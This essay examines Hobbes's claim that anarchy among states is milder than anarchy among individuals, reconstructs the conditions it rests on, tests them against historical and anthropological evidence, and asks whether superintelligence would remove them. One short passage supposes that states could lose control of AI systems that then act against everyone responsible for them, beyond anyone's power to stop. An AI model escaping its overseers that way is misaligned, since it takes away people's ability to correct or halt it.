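# Hobbes's claim that anarchy among states is milder than anarchy among individuals, and whether AI changes it

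## What Hobbes said about individuals and kings without a common power

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people who live without a government are in a state of war with one another, which makes their lives miserable. He accepted that states, which have no government above them, are also in a state of war. But he denied that the same misery follows, because rulers who face each other armed still protect their subjects' work. This exception holds only under certain conditions, and some of the effects people fear from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would remove those conditions.

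Relations between states were a side topic for Hobbes. The English Civil War had led him to ask how people inside one country can live in peace. Hedley Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, says that relations between states fill no more than "a small cupboard" in the mansion of his philosophy, and Armitage (2006), in *Hobbes and the Foundations of Modern International Thought*, describes his remarks on states as "scattered and terse". Hobbes makes the exception for kings in a single sentence, so readers have to reconstruct the argument behind it from what he says about individuals.

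### The natural condition

In *De Cive*, which appeared in Latin in 1642 and in English in 1651, Hobbes compares his method to taking a watch apart to learn what each wheel does. To learn what government does, he imagines people as if their government had dissolved. He calls this the natural condition of mankind (later writers usually say "state of nature"), and its defining feature is that no common power keeps everyone in awe.

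Hobbes begins by claiming that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but never by enough to be safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, because prudence is only experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time. He adds drily that people must have equal shares of wisdom, since every man is contented with his own. This equality gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so when two people want the same thing, neither gives way.

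Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain. If a man plants crops and builds a farm, others can join forces to take it and perhaps his life, and whoever takes the farm then faces the same danger from the next group. Diffidence, Hobbes's word for distrust, makes people attack for safety. Nobody knows who is coming, so the most reasonable precaution is "anticipation", mastering as many others as possible before any of them grows strong enough to be a threat. Glory makes people attack for reputation, over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

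Hobbes's argument doesn't require most people to be wicked. In the preface to *De Cive* he says that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, we could not tell them apart, and so would have to suspect everybody. In *Leviathan* he adds that a few people who enjoy conquest for its own sake will force the rest to expand, including those who would gladly have stayed within modest bounds. As a lecturer at Pomona College describes it, people who gather no power are at the mercy of those who do, but gathering it makes them a threat to the others. Once each side thinks it would gain by striking first, each also has reason to fear that the other will.

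Hobbes then defines war as a period in which people are known to be willing to fight and nobody has any assurance that they will not. His whole argument depends on this definition. He compares war to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. People in the natural condition may therefore go for weeks without fighting and still be at war.

Hobbes argues that uncertainty ruins individuals who have no common power over them. In such a time, he writes, there is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". By industry he means productive work of every kind. Nobody in the natural condition owns anything beyond what he can get and keep by force, so everyone expects to lose the harvest and nobody sows. There is also no shipping, large buildings, geography, arts or society. Hobbes considers continual fear and the danger of violent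 death the worst of these conditions, and he sums up life without a common power as "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

People leave this condition by agreeing to set up a sovereign, a person or assembly that holds supreme power and acts for them all. Hobbes calls the resulting state a commonwealth. The passions that push people towards this agreement are the fear of death, the desire for the things that make life comfortable, and the hope of getting those things through their work. Work therefore appears twice in the argument, as something people lose without a government and as part of what they want from one.

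### Kings as evidence, and then as an exception

Hobbes expects readers to doubt all this, so he asks the doubter to consider his own habits. The doubter arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night, and locks his chests even at home. Hobbes also answers the objection that no such time of war ever existed. He concedes that it was never worldwide, but says that "the savage people in many places of America" live that way in his own day, and that civil war shows how people live once they lose a peaceful government.

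All of these examples have weaknesses. Locked doors show distrust among people who already have laws and officers to enforce them. Hobbes had no first-hand knowledge of America, and he concedes that small families there had government. Civil war shows how people behave after losing a government, when they already have armies and old grievances.

Kings are better evidence, because any reader in 1651 could see their forts. Hobbes introduces them with the words "though there had never been any time" when individuals lived at war with each other, so this example holds even if the reader rejects all the earlier ones. In *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, Grewal (2016) calls it Hobbes's "only sure example". He also reports the historian Richard Tuck's suggestion that early modern philosophers may have seen anarchy among princes first and then imagined that individuals must once have lived the same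 way, rather than the reverse.

Hobbes writes that "kings and persons of sovereign authority", meaning whoever holds supreme power, whether one ruler or an assembly, live "in continual jealousies", where jealousy has its older sense of suspicion. They do so "because of their independency". Nobody rules over them, which is the same cause he gave for war among individuals. He describes them as "in the state and posture of gladiators", armed opponents who are watching for an opening but may not be striking at this moment. This applies his weather definition of war to rulers. The weapons they point at one another are "forts, garrisons, and guns upon the frontiers of their kingdoms", and the eyes they fix on one another are "continual spies upon their neighbours". Hobbes calls this "a posture of war".

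Hobbes then makes an exception for kings. "But because they uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", he writes, the misery that goes with "the liberty of particular men" does not follow. To uphold industry is to keep people secure enough that work is worth their while, and "thereby" means that kings do this through the armed posture itself. Particular men are private individuals, and their liberty, which Hobbes does not mean as praise, is the freedom of people whom nobody governs.

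Hobbes uses the example of kings both to support his claim that where there is no common power there is war, and to show that war, as he defines it, does not always make people miserable. These uses are consistent, but the second means that kings are evidence for only half of what he says about individuals. For the other half, that living in such a war ruins people's lives, he has to rely on America, civil war and his reasoning about work.

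### The same comparison elsewhere in Hobbes

Hobbes repeatedly compared states to individuals, usually without adding that anarchy among states is milder. In the preface to *De Cive*, he starts with states. He observes that countries at peace with their neighbours still guard their frontiers with soldiers and their towns with walls, and asks why they do this if nobody fears the neighbours. He then turns to travellers who carry swords and householders who lock their trunks. In both cases he infers distrust from what they do, whatever they say about trusting each other.

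Hobbes puts the contrast more starkly in his dedication to the book, where he joins two old sayings, that man is a god to man and that man is a wolf to man. He says the first is true of citizens compared with one another and the second of cities. Within a commonwealth people can safely practise justice and charity, but between commonwealths even good men must resort to deceit and violence to protect themselves. His sentence about upholding subjects' industry depends on both the peace within commonwealths and the hostility between them.

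In chapter 13 of *De Cive*, on the duties of rulers, Hobbes describes the condition of commonwealths towards each other as "natural, that is to say, hostile". When they stop fighting they have only "a breathing time", not peace, and each watches the other and judges its own safety by the enemy's forces and plans. Treaties count for little, because in the natural condition any just fear makes an agreement void. Just before this, he lists what a ruler can do for subjects in this life: defend them from foreign enemies, keep the peace at home, let them grow rich as far as public security allows, and leave them a harmless liberty. These are all meant to let people quietly enjoy the wealth "which they have purchased by their own industry". This is the closest *De Cive* comes to the later exception, but Hobbes does not yet argue that protecting subjects' work limits the effects of hostility between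 commonwealths.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines the right of nature as each man's liberty to use his own power to preserve his own life, by whatever means he judges best. Later, in chapter 30, he says in a line that Bull quotes that every sovereign has "the same right, in procuring the safety of his people" as an individual has in saving his own body. Hobbes had held this view since *The Elements of Law* (1640). Armitage points to its last sentence, which says that the law of nature between man and man, before there is a commonwealth, becomes the law of nations between sovereigns afterwards. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* notes that chapter 30 also describes the people's safety as more than "a bare preservation". It includes the other contentments that people acquire by lawful industry, which the sovereign must also secure.

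Writers on international relations now call this reasoning the domestic analogy, the inference from how individuals fare without a government to how states fare without one. Grewal writes that Charles Manning and the scholars of the English School first used the term and that Bull made it popular. As Bull defines it, the analogy also includes a remedy, because it holds that states, like individuals, can live in an orderly way only under a common power.

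Hobbes says that sovereigns and ungoverned individuals have the same right, the same grounds for suspicion and the same posture of war. But he denies that war among sovereigns brings the same misery, and he never proposed a world state. The National Interest defends him against textbook critics who assume that he meant the parallel to be exact. On this reading, Hobbes stresses the equality of individuals to show why their lives are under constant threat. Once they form a state, that threat drops, and so does much of their motive to threaten people elsewhere. The industry clause would then have been part of the theory from the start.

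### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning behind the industry clause runs as follows.

1. Sovereigns have no common power over them, so they are in a condition of war.
2. The misery of ungoverned individuals comes from an insecurity that makes work pointless.
3. Armed sovereigns keep their subjects secure enough to work.
4. So the misery of ungoverned individuals does not follow from the condition of war among sovereigns.

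Step 1 is nearly true by definition, given what Hobbes means by war. Step 2 is a plausible claim about motives, but it leaves out the danger of violent death, which Hobbes called worse than poverty. A subject who works undisturbed for ten years can still die in an invasion in the eleventh, so the conclusion holds only if the sovereign keeps most subjects alive as well as at work. Bull is similarly cautious in his own summary, where he writes that life inside states is "not necessarily poor, nasty, brutish, or short".

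The argument depends mostly on step 3. Hobbes thought that people form commonwealths partly for security, and in a passage of *De Cive* that Grewal quotes, he says that peace at home is useless to people who cannot defend themselves against outsiders. But whether armed sovereigns do keep their subjects secure depends on weapons, distances and economies, and these conditions can change. Step 3 relies on at least four unstated conditions. The list of them is a reconstruction, since Hobbes never sets it out, although he and Bull both say things that support parts of it.

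1. *No state can easily overpower the rest.* Individuals strike first because a few men acting together can master any one man. If a state could master its neighbours as easily, they would have the same reason to attack it before it grew, and forts on the frontier would protect nobody's harvest.
2. *Attacks leave time to respond.* In *De Cive* Hobbes tells rulers to keep spies, whom he likens to the threads of a spider's web, and to have soldiers, ships and money ready in advance, because arming "after a blow is given" comes too late. The advice is useless unless some warning arrives before the blow does.
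3. *Defeat rarely kills a people.* A murdered man has no next harvest. A state that has been through a catastrophe may still have "another day", as Bull puts it, and so may most of the people in it.
4. *Rulers need their subjects' work.* Hobbes says that "the power of the Citizens, is the power of the City", and that even rulers who took their dominion by force want subjects who are strong in body and mind, to serve them better. A ruler with that motive protects work whether or not he is kind.

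Losing one condition would not always bring the misery back. A conqueror who overpowered every other state but still needed farmers would presumably leave them on their land, and Bull notes that Hobbes's theory gives people no good reason to refuse a conqueror who can protect them. A conqueror who had no use for farmers might not let them stay.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science, engineering, military planning and persuasion. People have several worries about what it would do to relations between states, and each bears on a different condition. A state that built it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The condition that no state can easily overpower the rest would then no longer hold. AI might also take away the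 time to respond, by planning and carrying out attacks faster than a government can notice them and decide what to do.

Other people fear that competition over AI would be fatal. States might use AI to make weapons that kill whole populations. Or they might lose control of AI systems, which would then act against the wishes of everyone responsible for them, with nobody able to stop or reverse what they did. In that case the winner's people could die along with the loser's, leaving Hobbes's sovereigns with nobody to protect.

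The remaining worry is that a ruler with machines that can farm, build, govern and fight may not need people to do these things. Unlike the other worries, it does not require a war or even a hostile neighbour. The ruler could lose his reason for upholding his subjects' industry even if the borders stayed peaceful for a century.

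## How hostile states protect their subjects' work, and how well they have done it

AI could take this protection away only if hostile states do protect their subjects' work. Hobbes claims that they do in step 3 of his argument, where he writes that kings "uphold thereby" the industry of their subjects. "Thereby" could refer to the guns on the frontier, to the business of preparing for war, or to the independence that makes kings suspicious of each other. The protection would have a different source on each reading, and so could fail in a different way.

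### What "thereby" refers to

Hobbes writes that sovereigns "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects" just after listing forts, garrisons, guns and spies, so the simplest reading is that these protect work. Forts keep foreign soldiers out of the fields, and spies tell the king when to send men to the forts. A farmer some distance behind the forts can expect to eat what he sows.

The word could also mean that preparing for war creates work, since a king who arms needs shipwrights, gunfounders and weavers. Hobbes did not think about wealth this way, though governments have often defended military budgets on these grounds. In chapter 13 of *De Cive*, he says that only labour and thrift are necessary to enrich subjects, and that the produce of land and sea helps. He rejects war as another source of wealth. Rome and Athens sometimes took so much plunder and tribute that they could stop taxing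 the poor and hand out money and land instead, but he compares war for profit to a die, "wherewith many lose their estates, but few improve them".

He also treats defence as a cost. Rulers must save for it in peacetime, because it is hard to get large sums quickly out of "close-fisted men", and he calls taxes the price subjects pay for peace. In *Leviathan* he describes taxes as wages for those who hold the public sword to defend private people at their trades. On this account, the trades pay for defence. If arming had kept the trades going, Hobbes could have said so to people who complained about their taxes, but he never does.

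Bull suggests the reading that starts from independence. He writes that the same sovereign powers create anarchy among states and make social life possible within them. Because a king answers to nobody, his neighbours cannot rely on him, and his subjects have to obey him, since they have no higher authority to appeal to. Bull adds that Hobbes thought of the sword of justice and the sword of defence as one sword.

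The text best supports the reading about defence, provided that defence includes keeping order at home. The strongest evidence is a sentence from chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, quoted in Evrigenis's working paper *The Early Modern Political Economy of Security* (2026). Hobbes says that a common power must defend people from foreign invasion and from "the injuries of one another", and "thereby" secure them well enough to live by their own industry. He uses "thereby" for the same purpose here, and it plainly means "by defending them", against foreigners and neighbours alike. Frontier forts alone could not do this, because a farmer safe from foreign armies can still lose his harvest to his neighbours. *De Cive* likewise lists defence and peace at home before wealth and liberty among the benefits that rulers owe their subjects.

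Evrigenis describes the result as a division of labour. People without a government have to guard themselves, which leaves little time or reason for projects that take years to bring any benefit. A sovereign takes over the guarding and frees them for other work. If he does it well, the country grows richer and can afford better protection, which helps it grow further. Evrigenis admits that Hobbes does not say this explicitly in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. This cycle would also make states more unequal over time, since some rulers would guard their subjects better than others.

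The philosopher Tom Sorell makes a more modest claim in a chapter of *International Political Theory after Hobbes* (Prokhovnik and Slomp, eds., 2010). He writes that an "international cold war" permits industry at home, while civil war and the natural condition do not. A hostile frontier does not by itself make work pointless. This fits Hobbes's definition of war as a known willingness to fight, but it protects subjects only until an army crosses the frontier.

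Sorell also finds reasons in Hobbes for rulers to avoid war. Chapter 24 of *Leviathan* says that hardly any country produces everything it needs and that most produce more than they need of something. They can get what they lack by trade, by labour or by "just Warre", but trade is usually the safest. A ruler therefore has reason to keep the peace where he can with the countries that supply him, and to discourage his subjects from wanting luxuries that they could get only by seizing them. If Sorell is right, protecting subjects' work depends partly on a ruler's restraint abroad, which weapons cannot replace.

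But hostility between states can also do harm inside their borders. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that foreign commonwealths miss few chances to weaken their neighbours, and do it for the good of their own subjects. The Pope backed Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French backed the barons who rebelled against King John. Hobbes does not consider this a failure of duty. In *De Cive* he tells rulers to reduce the power of any foreigners they suspect, "whether by sleight, or force". The freedom that lets a king keep order at home also lets him stir up disorder abroad, so protecting his own subjects may make another king's subjects less safe.

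An enemy abroad can also help hold a country together. In chapter 25 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes lists the few things that have kept large democracies going, including a foreign enemy that unites the people. He never says whether foreign hostility does more to unite a country or to divide it, which presumably varies by case.

### Bull's disarmament example

The reading about independence implies that states cannot keep order at home without being at least somewhat dangerous abroad. Bull defends this by imagining that all states agreed to disarm completely. They would still want enough force to keep the peace inside their borders, and disarmament plans generally allow for this. But a force that can put down a rebellion can also cross a frontier. Once the armies had gone, the country with the strongest police would have the strongest army, and its neighbours would have to take that into account.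 The dangers that disarmament was meant to end would return on a smaller scale. States could remove them only by giving up their police as well, and Bull thinks few of us would choose to live in a society without police.

The example shows that some danger remains wherever separate states can enforce their own laws, but not that the danger has to be as great as it is now. A police force with only pistols and vans could not overrun a country in a week, and neighbouring states would notice if it began buying tanks. Bull's choice between armed states and unpoliced societies also leaves out a single world police force. Within those limits, the example supports Hobbes, because it explains why subjects might reasonably accept rulers who frighten neighbouring states.

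### Rousseau's objection

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, writing about a century after Hobbes, thought that subjects had made a bad bargain. His fragments on "The State of War", which appear in *A Lasting Peace*, start from the same two facts as the industry clause: people live under law as individuals and in the state of nature as nations. Hobbes inferred that subjects escape the misery of the natural condition, but Rousseau concluded that they are "exposed to the evils of both conditions" and get the security they need from neither.

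Rousseau argues that nobody controls the prince. The prince's force is called law at home, where subjects lose even the will to resist it, and reason of state abroad, where foreigners lose the power to resist it. Rousseau imagines closing a book that praises the peace and justice of civil order, then looking around and seeing a starving crowd and rich people living off it. On the horizon he sees burning towns and a battlefield with ten thousand dead. He compares the quiet at home to that of Ulysses and his companions in the Cyclops's cave, waiting their turn to be eaten.

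Rousseau also rejects Hobbes's starting point. He defines war as a settled and open intention to destroy or weaken an enemy state, so only states can be at war. Individuals may fight, but they are not in a standing war that a government could rescue them from. If he is right, states created war, and Hobbes is wrong to credit them with replacing a terrible war among individuals with a milder one among kings.

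Hobbes knew that rulers could misuse the armed posture he defends. In chapter 29 he lists "the insatiable appetite, or *Bulimia*, of enlarging Dominion" among the diseases of a commonwealth, along with the wounds that enemies inflict on states that have it. He compares conquered lands that never properly join the conqueror's state to wens, or growths on the skin, which are often a burden and safer to lose than to keep. He therefore thought that conquest usually defeats the purpose for which people set up a sovereign. But he gives no one the authority to stop a king who disagrees, and a king's fear for his own safety always gives him some reason to want his neighbour's land. Sovereigns have nobody stronger to rely on, whereas private people under a government, Sorell argues, can stop accumulating because they can rely on the sovereign's strength.

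The best reply to Rousseau is that Hobbes only compares subjects with people who have no government, and does not deny that subjects suffer under bad kings and in foreign wars. Subjects who suffer some oppression and some foreign war may still be better off than people living in complete anarchy, so Rousseau would need to show that the two together harm people more than living without a state would.

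Rousseau's history of mankind gives Hobbes some support. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Rousseau says that once people settled near each other and began to care about each other's opinion, they avenged every insult, "and men grew bloody and cruel". Each man was the only judge of the wrongs done to him, much as in Hobbes. Rousseau thought most of the stateless peoples known to Europeans lived at this stage. He also thought it was the happiest time in human history, and that farming and metalworking ruined it. Both men were guessing, but researchers have since tried to count violent deaths in societies with and without states.

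### Violent deaths without states

Researchers have two main ways to estimate how often people in stateless societies killed each other. Archaeologists search old skeletons for embedded arrowheads, crushed skulls and forearms broken while warding off a blow. Anthropologists ask people how their relatives died and build family histories from the answers. Skeletons can understate violence because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, or overstate it because massacre sites attract attention and publication. Family histories can mislead because most of the living societies that anthropologists studied had already met traders, soldiers, new diseases or guns from states.

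The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley collected evidence of both kinds in *War Before Civilization* (1996) to refute the idea that people without states lived in peace. He estimated that a typical tribal society lost about half a percent of its population to war each year. At that rate, he calculated, the wars of the twentieth century would have killed about two billion people.

Steven Pinker extended the comparison in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Violence caused an average of about 15 percent of deaths at 21 archaeological sites, with a range from none to 60 percent. The average was 14 percent in eight hunter-gatherer societies and about 25 percent in ten societies that combined hunting with growing crops. He put the share for the twentieth-century world at about 3 percent, counting genocides and man-made famines as well as wars. He also compared yearly deaths from war, which averaged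 524 per 100,000 people in 27 stateless societies. The twentieth-century rates were about 144 for Germany, about 135 for Russia, and about 60 for the whole world, where the count again includes genocides and famines.

A person who faces a risk of 524 in 100,000 every year for thirty years has about a 15 percent chance of dying this way. At 60 in 100,000, the chance is under 2 percent. Adding ordinary murder to the figures for states would not close the gap, because the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the worldwide murder rate in 2021 at about 6 per 100,000.

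These averages cover very different societies, and critics say Pinker's list leans towards the violent ones. The anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg tried to avoid this bias in a 2013 paper in *Science*. They took 21 mobile forager societies from a standard anthropological sample, regardless of how violent they were, and found 148 lethal events in the ethnographic accounts. One person acted alone in more than half of these events, and almost two-thirds arose from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Nearly half came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the killing was murder and only a minority was war.

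This is a strong objection to the claim that foragers were constantly at war with other groups. It is a weaker objection to Hobbes, whose natural condition is about individuals. He expected people with no government to kill each other over gain, safety and reputation, and a man who kills a rival over a woman fits that description better than an organised raid does. Fry and Söderberg also counted events and did not calculate yearly deaths per thousand people, so we cannot tell from their results whether a forager was safer than a subject of a state.

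Two papers from 2017 challenge the comparison in another way. In *Current Anthropology*, Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt examined deaths from conflict between groups in 24 stateless societies, and deaths among the countries that fought in the world wars. Larger populations lost more people but a smaller share of their members. They argued that people in small societies are no more violent than people in states but are more vulnerable, because a few deaths make up a large part of a small group.

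Rahul Oka and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, described the same pattern with a power law. The number of people who die in a group's conflicts grows roughly as its population raised to an exponent below one. If the exponent were 0.75, a group with 10,000 times as many people would have 1,000 times as many deaths, and its death rate would be a tenth as high. The reason is partly practical, since a village of a hundred people may send thirty to fight, but no country of a hundred million sends thirty million. After allowing for population size, Oka and colleagues found no significant difference between small societies and modern states at war in the share of their population they mobilised or how deadly their fighting was.

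If these researchers are right, Pinker's figures do not show that governments make people gentler. But Hobbes's claim does not depend on that. The industry clause says that most subjects can work while a few soldiers guard the frontier, which is easier in a large country, where most people live far from the enemy. Survival that results from a state's size still supports his claim. The two papers do undermine the idea that sovereignty itself protects people, since a large enough population might get much of the same benefit under another arrangement, and a very small state might get little of it.

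The data also differ from Hobbes's argument in a more basic way. He compared kings with single individuals, but nobody has ever found a society of single individuals. The people in Keeley's and Pinker's tables lived in bands and villages, with elders, customs and allies, and much of the killing was between groups. A village that fears the next village is in some ways closer to Hobbes's kings than to his ungoverned men. Rousseau argued similarly in 1755 that the stateless peoples Europeans knew had long since left the first state of nature, so their cruelty could not show what people are like by nature. The figures compare small independent groups with large ones, and are only indirect evidence about people with no common power at all.

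Death rates also don't measure industry. Many of the most violent stateless societies, including some in the highlands of New Guinea, planted gardens, raised pigs and traded over long distances. Hobbes's claim that there is no farming without a common power is therefore false. A weaker claim may still be true, that fear keeps people from building things that take years to become worth the effort. A good test would compare how the same people work with a state and then without one.

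### Somalia before and after its state collapsed

Somalia comes close to such a test. The government of Siad Barre, dictator since 1969, collapsed in January 1991, and for many years no successor controlled the whole country. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 indicators of welfare in the last years of the state (1985–1990) and in a later period of statelessness (2000–2005). Fourteen had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 to about 48 years. Infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per thousand births, and deaths of mothers in childbirth from 1,600 to 1,100 per 100,000. More people had sanitation and telephones. Adult literacy, school enrolment and measured income per head fell, though Leeson thought the official figures had exaggerated income before the collapse.

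Somalis also kept working without a government. Herders sold more cattle across the border in Kenya, and private companies built telephone networks. They could do this because clans enforced customary law and traders hired armed guards, so there was still some power to hold people to agreements, though it fell far short of the sovereign that Hobbes thought necessary.

Leeson compared having no state with having a government that stole from its people and, in 1988, bombed its own city of Hargeisa. He did not conclude that having no state is better than having any state. Step 3 fails under a ruler like Barre, because he has forts and guns but does not use them to uphold his subjects' industry. Rousseau's complaint about princes whom nobody controls fits Barre well, and Somalia is the clearest evidence here that an armed sovereign can leave people worse off than they would be without him.

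However, the result depends heavily on the years Leeson chose. His figures skip the 1990s, which began with civil war and a famine that together killed hundreds of thousands of people. They stop before late 2006, when Ethiopian troops entered the country to support a weak transitional government against the Islamic courts that held Mogadishu. Another famine killed about a quarter of a million people between 2010 and 2012. Medicine and aid were also improving health in much of the world, so part of the gain might have come under almost any government. The comparison cannot separate their effects from those of statelessness, because nobody can observe how Somalia would have fared with a government in the same years.

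### The average toll and the worst case

Averages over a century also hide how bad the worst years were. Hobbes published the industry clause three years after the Thirty Years War, in which armies from across Europe fought over the German lands of the Holy Roman Empire from 1618 to 1648. In 1940 the historian Günther Franz estimated that the countryside had lost about 40 percent of its people and the towns about a third. Later historians have usually estimated losses of roughly 15 to 20 percent for the Empire as a whole, though some regions lost more than half. Hunger and disease, which followed the armies, caused most of the deaths, and some of the lost population had fled.

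Hobbes could reply that the war was partly the kind of civil war he had warned about, because the emperor and the princes disputed each other's authority and nobody was clearly sovereign in the Empire. But Swedish, French and Spanish armies did much of the damage, and their kings were sure of their own authority. Those kings' subjects were comparatively safe because the fighting took place on someone else's land.

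The First World War killed about nine or ten million soldiers and millions of civilians. The Second killed perhaps 60 million people, most of them civilians. About 27 million were Soviet citizens, more than an eighth of the Soviet population. Poland lost about a sixth of its people, and half of the dead were Jews whom Nazi Germany murdered in the Holocaust. Frontier defences had failed to protect these people, and Germany's Jewish victims also included some of its own subjects.

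The table compares these cases with Pinker's averages. The last three figures are the estimates above divided by population and number of years, so they are approximate.

| People and period | Deaths per 100,000 a year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 27 stateless societies, average | 524 | War deaths |
| World, twentieth century | 60 | Wars, genocides and man-made famines |
| Germany, twentieth century | 144 | War deaths |
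| Holy Roman Empire, 1618–1648 | 500 to 700 | Population loss from all causes |
| World, 1939–1945 | about 430 | Deaths from the Second World War |
| Soviet Union, 1941–1945 | about 3,000 | Excess deaths from all causes |

The figures for the Empire and the Soviet Union include deaths from disease and hunger, so they are not strictly comparable with the figure for stateless societies. Even so, they show that a state at its worst can be as dangerous as an average stateless society, or several times more dangerous, for years at a time. Stateless societies had terrible years too. In about 1325, at Crow Creek in what is now South Dakota, attackers killed nearly 500 people, perhaps 60 percent of the village. But a massacre like that destroyed one village, while a war between large states can kill tens of millions.

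The historical average is a poor guide to what people under rival states should expect, because most wars are small and a few enormous ones largely determine the average. In a 2016 paper in *Physica A*, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb fitted a distribution to the largest wars of the past two thousand years, with the world's population as the upper limit on deaths. The average war it implies is considerably deadlier than the average war on record, because the record contains too few of the rare, huge wars. They also found no trend in how often such wars occur, so several quiet decades are weak evidence that the danger has fallen.

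Pinker's figures therefore support Hobbes fairly well for the past, when even the worst wars left most of a people alive. They are much weaker evidence about a future war that could kill nearly everyone, as many people have feared a nuclear war would, because the average does not yet include a war of that kind.

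## Why a state is harder to destroy than a person, and what nuclear weapons changed

Hobbes's exception for kings depends on their upholding the industry of their subjects, so it would no longer hold after a war that killed nearly everyone. Few rulers had to consider such a war before 1945, because a state is much harder to destroy than a person.

### Sleep, illness and single blows

In his *Political Treatise*, the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1677) agreed with Hobbes that two states relate to each other as two men do in the state of nature, with one exception. A state can take precautions against a stronger neighbour, but a man alone cannot secure himself, because he has to sleep every day, is often ill or grieving, and eventually grows old.

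Spinoza doesn't explain how a commonwealth manages this, but its members probably take turns. Some soldiers stand watch while others rest, and recruits replace the old and the sick. Hobbes's strongest man has to sleep, and then the weakest can cut his throat, but a well-run country always has someone on guard.

A family or a band of friends could also post a guard at night, but Hobbes thought that small groups gain little safety from this, because a few extra men on the other side can decide the fight. *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought* (Jaede, 2015) quotes a passage from *The Elements of Law* in which he says that enough people must join together that "the odds of a few" give the enemy no certain advantage. One extra man is a large advantage when three fight two, but makes no difference between armies of 50,000.

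Size also slows a war down. Bull takes this point from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* (1832). Clausewitz says that war is a series of separate blows, never one instantaneous blow, and that each side can reconsider between them. One reason he gives is that a country cannot use all its strength at once. It may send its whole army forward, but its rivers, fortresses and population stay where they are, and its allies take time to arrive. A government that has lost one battle therefore still has something to fight or bargain with.

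Clausewitz also thought that the results of war are never absolute, since the loser may find defeat only "a passing evil". In 1806 Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army within weeks, and the French took Clausewitz prisoner. Prussia lost about half its territory in the peace treaty of 1807, but eight years later its troops helped to beat Napoleon at Waterloo.

Some defeated states never recovered, or did so only after a very long time. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of Poland in 1795, and no independent Polish state returned until 1918. But most Poles lived through the partition, and Jaede shows that Hobbes distinguished the death of a state from the death of its people. Hobbes says that when an army can no longer hold the field, the commonwealth dissolves and its subjects may submit to the victor. The victor has good reason to accept them, because he cannot become their sovereign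 unless they obey him in return for protection. Hobbes praised the Romans for giving conquered peoples Roman privileges, and even the name of Romans.

Hobbes also knew of victors who massacred the people they defeated. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, he writes that Cromwell killed or exterminated "a great part" of the Irish. He had translated Thucydides, who tells how the Athenians killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children. So a victor in 1651 could destroy a people, but only by choosing to kill them town by town over months or years. Most victors had no reason to do this because they wanted taxpayers.

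### Equality among people and among states

In Hobbes's natural condition nobody is safe, because anybody can kill anybody. Bull points out that states have never been equally vulnerable in this way. Great powers have less to fear than small ones, and islands have often had less to fear than countries with land frontiers. Between the world wars people described Canada as a "fireproof house", while Belgium and the Netherlands were on the front line. Bull considers this inequality a basic condition of order among states. A great power has little reason to attack a distant small country out of fear, since that country could not hurt it much.

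Bull's argument is more reassuring for Canada than for Belgium, which Germany invaded in 1914 and again in 1940. Jaede argues almost the reverse, that states are safest when they are roughly equal. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes says a commonwealth is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not so conspicuous that it tempts him to attack. In a later dialogue on the common law, he says that fear may keep commonwealths quiet for a time, but that they will invade each other "upon every visible advantage". Jaede infers from these passages that states with similar numbers of obedient subjects will tend to leave each other alone. He calls this equality artificial because it comes from how people have organised themselves, not from their bodies.

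Bull and Jaede can both be right, because the effect of equality depends on what the parties are equal at. Two individuals are about equally able to kill each other by surprise, so each has reason to strike first, whereas two states of similar strength are about equally able to withstand an attack, so neither expects to gain much by striking first. In both cases the danger depends on how likely an attack is to succeed. Inequality makes success less likely against the strong and more likely against the weak.

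Jaede thinks being artificial also helps states coexist in other ways. People made the state, so they can dissolve it and rebuild it under another ruler, and former enemies can become fellow subjects. A sovereign can also improve his judgement with counsellors and spies, which makes him less likely than a frightened man to start a fight he cannot win. But kings have often ignored good advice, and an equality that depends on organisation can disappear within a generation if, for example, one country falls into civil war while its neighbour adopts a better gun.

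### How far states resemble Hobbes's individuals

In *Political Theory and International Relations*, Beitz (1979) asked whether the comparison between states and individuals holds. He wanted to refute the view that states have no moral duties to each other because a state that kept the rules when others did not would only expose itself to them. Beitz says Hobbes's argument supports that view only if at least four things are true.

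1. The actors in international relations are states.
2. States have roughly equal power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
3. Each state can run its internal affairs independently of the internal policies of others.
4. Without a superior power to enforce rules of cooperation, nobody can rely on others to keep them.

Beitz argues that all four are false. Equal power is the easiest to reject, since some states are far more powerful than others. A defender of Hobbes could make the weaker claim that no state can dominate all the others. Beitz grants that this might make it dangerous for a state to follow moral rules when others don't. But it would not excuse powerful states, which are often secure enough to take some risks to improve the rules for everyone.

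Beitz thinks states are not independent, because governments need one another to reach their goals at home. Employment, prices and growth in one country depend on policies in others, so countries' interests partly coincide. To the objection that states which want more from each other have more to fight about, he replies that war would often wreck the trade and institutions a government was trying to benefit from, and that armies are ill-suited to getting many of the things governments now want.

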